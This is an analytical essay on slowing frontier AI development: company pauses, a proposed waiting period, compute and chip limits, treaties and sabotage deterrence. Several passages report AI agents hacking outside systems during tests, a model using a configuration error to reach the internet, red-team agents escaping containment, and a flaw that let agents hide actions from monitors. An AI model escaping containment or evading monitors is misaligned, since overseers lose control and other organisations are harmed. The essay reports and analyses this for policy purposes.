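The research could be worth its cost even if a slowdown is unlikely. Suppose a five-year programme costs $1 billion, there is a 5% chance that governments will need to slow AI, and, if they do, there is a 20% chance that the research makes this possible when it otherwise wouldn't be. The programme then has a 1% chance of making a needed slowdown possible, so it pays for itself if that slowdown would be worth more than $100 billion. The United States gave up several times that much output in its response to Covid-19. But if the research also created a 1% chance that somebody would misuse the resulting tools and do equal damage, the expected benefit would disappear.

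### Objections to paying for it

Safety research can make AI more capable. Alignment research is the most likely to do this, as the use of human feedback to build ChatGPT showed. Published tests also give developers something to train on, and chips designed only to run models could make AI cheaper to use. Funders can respond by keeping some tests secret and favouring work with little commercial value, such as detecting hidden training.

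Public money can also replace private money. If CAISSI gave a company $10 million of compute for alignment and the company would have spent $7 million of its own on the same work, safety research would grow by only $3 million. The company could then spend its $7 million on its next model. This is a problem for IFP's proposal to subsidise companies' alignment teams. Grants to outside researchers displace less private spending, and contracts could require companies to maintain their own safety spending.

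Another objection is that research lets governments look busy while they avoid a decision. CAISI's recent history supports this worry. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before the government blocked them, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. No AI company or federal agency is legally required to listen to the centre, and a larger budget would let it produce more findings without creating such a requirement.

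Governments could reduce the danger by deciding in advance what they would do if a test crossed a threshold. IFP wants such guidelines, but it doesn't want governments or companies to commit to following them. Without that commitment, officials could respond to an alarming result by merely ordering another study.

The state may also fund the wrong methods. In 2023, leaders of the House science committee warned that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed even about the field's scope, according to Focus Technica's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*. The lawmakers feared that grants would go to tests that didn't measure what they were supposed to. Prizes are a partial answer, since a funder pays only when something works and doesn't have to choose the approach. They suit a well-defined task, such as detecting AI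 training from power readings. They are much less useful for alignment, where researchers often can't agree on what counts as success.

Political interference is a more immediate risk than honest error. The White House removed CAISSI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and in June 2026 it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Spreading grants across universities, foundations and several countries would protect the research better than giving all the money to one agency. IFP thinks its consortium could run on philanthropy alone if necessary, but doubts that rival companies would cooperate as closely without the government.

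The strongest objection is that someone could abuse a tool for halting AI. A president with a remote switch could turn off a critic's data centre or spare a favoured company. Hackers or a foreign government might find a way to use the switch too. A registry of chips would let officials see who has computing power and where. If chips ran only approved models, whoever approved the models would decide which companies survived. The Berkeley professors themselves warn that the developers could become "privileged monopolists".

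Defenders of the research can reply that governments already have blunt ways to stop AI. In 2026 the American government used export controls, without any special hardware, to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. More precise tools might let a government restrict dangerous training without interrupting other work, but they would also make stopping AI easier, so a government might do it more often.

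The risk of abuse depends heavily on the design. A power meter can only measure electricity use, but a remote lock could be used to shut down the chips a business relies on, so governments could fund monitoring and leave enforcement to courts. If a treaty required locks, engineers could design them to need keys from several countries. IFP says policymakers should avoid creating any system that someone is likely to misuse, and its verification proposals focus on checking how people use chips rather than switching them off.

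## What happened when AI companies slowed themselves

A company can slow its own AI research without waiting for a law or for its rivals. This helps even when nobody follows if the main danger is an accident in its own data centres, but if the danger comes from whichever company is least careful, it helps only when others also slow down or copy the safeguards the company develops. In Gan's model, most of the benefit disappears when one company holds back alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, which provides some evidence of how their rivals react.

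### The race to the top

Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy assumes that rivals will copy a company that sets a good example. Amodei's main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such rejections, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

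Amodei thinks setting an example works best for the leading company but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A stronger Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their next models sooner. He also says a company can set an example to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz argues in response on thezvi that a company that can set an example from second place doesn't need to push the frontier forward. He also worries that applicants will praise Anthropic's safety practices just to seem like a good fit, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

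The strategy makes AI safer overall only if the practices rivals copy reduce danger more than the extra speed increases it. Nobody has measured either effect. Rivals are also less likely to copy expensive practices, such as slowing down, than cheap ones.

### What OpenAI stopped

The companies' own statements are the source for most of what outsiders know about the slowdowns of 2026.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | Length |
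|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security work and product launches | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of newer versions | No end date |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and some hacking tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks |
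| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Work on existing models | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until its misuse filters improve |
| Anthropic, from November | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Safety work, and research with older models | 14 days per model |

OpenAI's August pause had two causes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its unreleased Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities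 outpaced safety.

OpenAI spent the two weeks securing its research systems and expanding its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause an activity if a monitor reports a likely serious violation and they can't rule it out within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest training run restarted on 28 August, and Astra reached its first customers in early September.

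Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they found. The agents still found ways out a month after the August security work, which suggests that two weeks had not been enough.

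METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

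On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This delayed a release, but UK AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI kept developing the Astra line.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's August measures also followed break-ins by its own models, which had reached other organisations' systems during hacking tests because a testing partner left an internet connection on. Anthropic suspended some of these tests and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Suspending the tests removed an immediate hazard, but Anthropic also learned less about what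 its new models could do.

By contrast, Amodei says that no incident or credible fear of one caused the pre-training delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. The 100 are about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, though they come from the teams that build its models.

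In its October filing for an initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic had already told investors that it had postponed pre-training by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that define it) from theft. In a November essay, Amodei gave better alignment as a second reason.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the separate hold on releases was because Anthropic's misuse classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The hold came after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

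The 14-day wait probably slows research by much less than 14 days, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the company would lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting two weeks to use it. If the model would double the speed of research, the company would lose two weeks of progress. The rule still gives people a short time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

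Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date, and that the essay doesn't say who will check the 14-day rule. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt. The article still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in an IPO filing carries legal risk.

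### What the delays cost

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Anthropic warned in its filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so delaying a model could cost it a lot of revenue.

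Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. If a six-week delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, revenue would run roughly 16% below its previous path for as long as growth continued at that rate. The real loss should be smaller, because sales of existing models can keep growing during the delay. But since late 2025 Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whatever happens to its business.

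Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it is some evidence that they didn't expect the delay to do much harm.

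Holding back the Mythos model may have set Anthropic back further. The company withheld it from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week in February 2025 to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). In the tests, the model was less capable than staff had feared. Amodei still called the decision "painful" because of the competition.

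### What rivals did

Google kept releasing models. It brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google had its own reason to be cautious, since it had reported in September that Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May.

Meta's record is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg said companies should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a "cartel". But another ETV Bharat article, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that Meta had held back one of its Muse models. Meta's models had also broken into another company's systems during a test.

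OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, but each was responding to incidents involving its own models, so the timing isn't good evidence that one inspired the other. They still competed with each other. On 22 September, during OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol within minutes of each other.

Rivals were quicker to copy promises about oversight. Anthropic pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI matched the pledge. Amodei adds that the White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. This is a success for the race to the top, although Mowshowitz says both companies have given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

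There is little evidence so far that pausing helped competitors. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company struggled against OpenAI and others. He attributes this mainly to the strength of Astra, Anthropic's data-retention rules and customers' dislike of some of its models. OpenAI did well that quarter despite pausing twice. Pauses of two weeks or less are probably too short for their effects to be distinguished from those of ordinary differences between products, and by early December it was too soon to judge Anthropic's longer delay.

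### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had once made a stronger commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs at each level of capability. The company pledged to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

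The reasoning is familiar from game theory. Stopping alone achieves little if a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway. But the policy provides for some delay. According to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, if Anthropic had a two-month lead and its safety case failed, it would have to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead ran out. The lead therefore limits how long Anthropic must wait, however dangerous the model is.

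Amodei says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, its six-week delay would use up half the lead, and the policy would require at most another six weeks of delay. Mowshowitz takes the IPO filing to mean that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and that most measures beyond embedded evaluators must apply across the industry.

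### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slowdown. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output much like price-fixing. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from. The companies could face prosecution, and customers who won a lawsuit could collect three times their losses.

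Good intentions are a weak defence in competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. The 2023 proposal *Coordinated Pausing* named competition law as a major obstacle to its plan.

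Companies can still cooperate in other ways. They can publish safety research, lobby together for a law and, with some care, develop common tests. An agreement to run the same safety test would be much easier to defend than one that limited training or set release dates. A company can also pause alone and hope that others follow, but a public offer to slow down if a named rival does too could look like an invitation to collude.

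Government can remove much of this risk. The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, though private parties could still sue. Congress can grant an exemption or impose the same limit on every company. OpenAI says it wants shared standards because it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies meet comparable standards. Competition law is a good explanation for why companies don't agree to pause together, but it doesn't stop any of them from pausing alone.

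### Who gains from restraint

Critics have long suspected that leading companies call for restraint to protect their position. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that some people saw Amodei as a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI and shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier companies lets incumbents write the rules and keep new competitors out.

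The suspicion is plausible because the cost of complying with rules is partly fixed. If testing and paperwork cost every frontier developer $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 10% of the revenue of a challenger that earned $1 billion. Amodei notes that the California and New York laws he supports exempt companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less. According to Ford, startups dispute that such thresholds free them from higher compliance burdens.

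Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising. Amodei published his first pacing essay 10 days before the release of Opus 5.5, and his second 11 days after the company's shares began trading. But Anthropic releases models so often that almost any date would be close to a launch. In its IPO filing, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

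A draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress is better evidence about its motives. According to Tech Trenches, which draws on a leaked copy, the government could have halted a model only by persuading a judge that the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic later said it would change that part, and Amodei writes in his essay that states should be free to go further in most areas. The draft suggests that the company wanted lighter rules than its public statements implied, which is an ordinary commercial motive but doesn't fit well with a plan to burden rivals with regulation.

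Self-interest and sincere concern can also lead to the same policy. A company that really fears an accident will want rules that bind its rivals, because otherwise it loses customers to them by being cautious. Outsiders could learn more from what a company does when caution hurts its business and from records they can check. For example, the evaluators already working inside Anthropic could confirm when pre-training starts in January and whether any new model did capability research during its first 14 days.

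## Slowing AI by law and by treaty

A company that slows down alone can't make its rivals follow, and competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on limits. Governments can bind every company in their countries by law, and can bind one another by treaty. By December 2026, the options ranged from a voluntary pledge to a draft treaty that would ban large-scale AI training worldwide.

| Design | What it limits | Who decides | How a breach would come to light |
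|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing directly; companies promise controls and audits | Each company | An auditor the company hires |
| Amodei's five principles | Unsafe training, use and release, and how soon a new model may help build the next | A government agency | Compulsory tests and evaluators inside the company |
| OpenAI's proposal | How capable models become, one step at a time | Developers, through a shared standard | Published scores; no checker named |
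| Compute cap | The size of a training run | A legislature or regulator | Chip counts, power meters and company records |
| Data centre moratorium | Construction of new data centres | Congress | Building sites are hard to hide |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | The states that control the chip supply chain | Factory monitoring and a census of chips |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Large training runs and research that makes training more efficient | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, spying and whistleblowers |

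### The White House Accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees everything.

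Companies have since promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz. The committee will also judge whether the accord is being kept.

A company therefore designs its own controls and picks the auditor who examines them. The accord sets no common test, so two companies could both pass while meeting very different standards. It also has no penalty for failing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

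The accord could still help prepare for a law. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the companies would already have auditors who knew their systems.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to make oversight compulsory for frontier companies, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single careless company could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out what each of his principles would require:

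1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
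4. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. An agency such as CAISSI would set thresholds of capability. It could stop the training or use of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute but proposes no values for them. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, so a regulator might learn that a company has crossed a threshold only after the dangerous model is on the company's servers, where someone could steal it or it could misbehave.

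Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, he writes that he can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its own policy. Amodei's best answer is the power to block models, but an agency can use it well only if its staff understand the models, and CAISSI's budget is small.

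The waiting period is the most concrete of the five ideas, so it is the easiest to test. Gould and Bostock (2026) did so in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

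Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. In the model, each day of a 60-day rule adds 2.1 days of delay, so delaying AI by a year would take a wait of at least 174 days. It would probably take more, since each day of a 14-day rule adds 2.6 days and the return seems to shrink as waits get longer. These figures are rough because the model covers events that have not happened, but they suggest that a waiting period is more useful for studying a new AI model than for slowing AI.

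A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable". Measuring the total gain since the last wait would prevent this.

### OpenAI's rising ceiling

OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise in steps as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each step. OpenAI wants the test for the first step to be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

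Such a ceiling needs a measure that every company can use. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. Testers take text that the model did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would score 0.

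*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives approximate scores on the company's own code. The last column shows the constant probability that would produce each score, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent chance given to each correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
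| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Small changes in perplexity have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Developers can also measure perplexity during pre-training, rather than waiting to test the finished model. It usually falls smoothly, so they could stop a run before it reached the limit.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment would keep up.

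He also lists the measure's faults. A serious one is that perplexity does not measure gains made after pre-training. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. The progress between them came almost entirely from later training and from teaching models to reason, so a perplexity limit set in 2023 could have allowed all of it.

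Companies also use different test texts and different rules for splitting text into tokens, which makes their scores hard to compare. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. If it were 0.6, a fall of 0.08 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error for a model starting at 0.99, but half for one starting at 0.76.

The score also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models were better than people at guessing the next token. A standard would need other tests to compare models with people.

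Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a breach. Without these details, it can't yet restrain anyone. Publishing the scores was still useful because a later regulator could use them. Mowshowitz has urged Anthropic and Google to publish theirs.

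### Caps on compute and data centres

A cap on compute can apply before a model exists, because a company planning a training run knows roughly how many operations it will take. Laws already use compute thresholds for this reason. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California's law uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Both thresholds trigger duties such as risk assessments but do not forbid larger runs.

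A binding cap on training compute would weaken as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would have to cut a limit of 10²⁶ operations to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ within two years, and companies would fight each new cut. The cap would also not cover the compute a finished model uses to reason for longer about a problem.

Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which NDTV dates to June 2026, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. The bill has not got beyond committee.

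Inspectors could easily spot a data centre under construction, but the bill would be slow to affect AI development. Praveen Agrawal, who heads the Indian arm of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that capacity already being built should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. Owners could also put better chips into existing buildings, and companies could build abroad. But the bill may be easier to pass than a law about training runs, because it can attract voters who worry about electricity prices or water and have no opinion on superintelligence.

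### Ending the supply of training chips

The Berkeley professors who propose chips that can run only approved models would use them for a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making any other chips for AI. They write in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more.

Proposals for a treaty to slow AI rely on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes when shipped, and depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore cut off production, and a country that wanted to cheat would struggle to build a replacement supply chain in secret. Researchers who need chips that can train models might work in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would declare their work.

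Chips already in use are the main gap in the pause. The pause depends on phasing them out before training becomes efficient enough to do with a small hidden stock.

The professors think cooperation could last because each country would face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each year of the pause is worth 1 to a country, and cheating brings a single gain of 5 but ends the pause for good. If the country values each year at 90% of the year before, keeping the pause is worth 10 in total, more than it would gain by cheating. If it values each year at 75%, the pause is worth only 4, so it cheats. The professors worry that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to keep the pause.

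The reasoning is also weak because it assumes that the others can punish a cheat later. If cheating produced a superintelligence that gave the cheat permanent dominance, they might be unable to do so.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The strictest detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

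The threshold of 16 H100s, though small compared with a modern data centre, follows from the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations, so someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could do little damage quickly.

The limit is about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could train a model as good as GPT-4 without exceeding the limit within three years of GPT-4's training. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient or advances towards superintelligence.

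That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a better training method can fit on a few pages and inspectors can't count methods as they count chips. The proposal would combine legal prohibitions with several kinds of monitoring, but a researcher working alone could still escape notice. A ban would also affect ordinary computer science, where people improve algorithms for many reasons. Its defenders can reply that an idea is dangerous mainly when someone tests it at scale, and large tests need chips.

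Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government yet has the political will for such a treaty, and that advances in AI could make it inadequate, a risk that grows with each year of delay.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

States might also hold each other back without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Their argument goes roughly like this:

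1. A state that gained sole control of superintelligence, or lost control of it, would threaten every other state's survival.
2. Rivals would rather attack its project than accept that threat.
3. AI projects are easy to damage, because they depend on large data centres, power supplies and staff whom a spy could recruit.
4. Each state can therefore expect sabotage if it bids for dominance, and has reason not to try.

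They think the great powers are already in this position. Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to attacks on power plants or missile strikes on data centres. The threat would not depend on inspectors or trust, but it would give each side a reason to accept inspections, which could show that its data centres gave rivals no cause to attack.

Deterrence works only if a state can detect the act it wants to deter. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial research until late. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a rival might have only weeks to notice, decide and act. A government afraid of acting too late might attack a project that posed no threat.

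Sabotage may also cause little delay. If a rival could carry out one attack every six months and each delayed the project by two months, the project would still advance at two-thirds of its former speed. Stopping it would take more frequent or more violent attacks, and bombing a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. Supporters can reply that this fear makes deterrence work, and that the largest clusters are too big and use too much electricity to hide. This reply is stronger for today's giant training runs than for a stolen model running at many small sites.

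A treaty still needs a threat behind it, since someone must act if a member cheats or an outsider refuses to join. It adds agreement on what is prohibited, and inspections that help states avoid attacking by mistake. Sabotage has the advantage of being available now.

### The case against legal limits

Any law that lets officials stop an AI model creates a new risk that they will use that power badly. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei discusses aligning AI but not aligning the officials who could switch it off.

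Regulators would often make honest mistakes even with good tests. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, the regulator would block four of the five dangerous ones and nine or ten safe ones. About 70% of the blocked models would be safe, and the regulator would miss one dangerous model. A second, independent test before a long ban would reduce false alarms.

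Amodei proposes that authorities follow clear procedures before blocking a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Congress could add court review and an expiry date. Even without a regulator, officials have already used export controls to stop two Anthropic models. A law with stated grounds and a right of appeal might constrain officials more than export controls do.

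Le Pogam also argues that rules protect incumbents, but whether they do depends on the kind of rule. The fixed cost of audits favours large companies unless a law exempts small ones, as Amodei's proposal would. A limit on capability hurts incumbents at first, because it stops the leading companies while the others catch up. The hardwired pause is the most worrying because it would entrench the owners of the few approved models.

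A law that covers only frontier companies would not apply to someone who further trains a stolen model, which takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch. It might also exclude classified government projects unless Congress wrote the law to include them. Limits on large training runs cannot stop someone from training a stolen model further, but keeping the strongest models few and well guarded makes theft less likely. Secret projects that start from scratch remain easier to find, at least while they need hundreds of thousands of chips.

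Every limit based on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A regulator can respond by lowering the cap, restricting research or accepting that the limit will only last a few years. A temporary limit can satisfy someone who wants time for safety work, but not someone who thinks superintelligence will be deadly whenever it arrives, which is why the institute's draft goes so much further than Amodei's principles.

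### Washington after the elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by NDTV, 73% of Americans said technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society, and 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to workers.

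Such answers are clearer evidence of worry than of support for a particular limit. A voter may fear job losses and still oppose a slowdown that lets China catch up. The polls would be more useful if pollsters asked people to choose between those outcomes.

Trump rejects calls to slow AI, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. With 259 Democrats in a full House, an override would need 31 Republican votes there and 11 in the Senate. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that he expects no sweeping law before 2029, but does expect hearings and closer scrutiny of data centres. The Nasdaq still fell 5.5% on the Thursday after the election, which NDTV attributes to fears of slower expansion.

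Narrower bills have a better chance. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reports and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. The states may act first, since Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30.

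### China and the Manchester Compact

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Amodei applauded the White House for both steps. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. The channel places no limits on AI development, but any treaty would need officials who already know how to exchange such information.

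The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants coordination with China alongside strict controls on chips. Each policy makes it harder to win support for the other. The controls add to Chinese suspicions that the United States wants to contain China, while their American supporters would see little reason to give them up in a deal. A deal would probably have to offer Beijing something in return for inspections, such as access to chips that can only run approved models.

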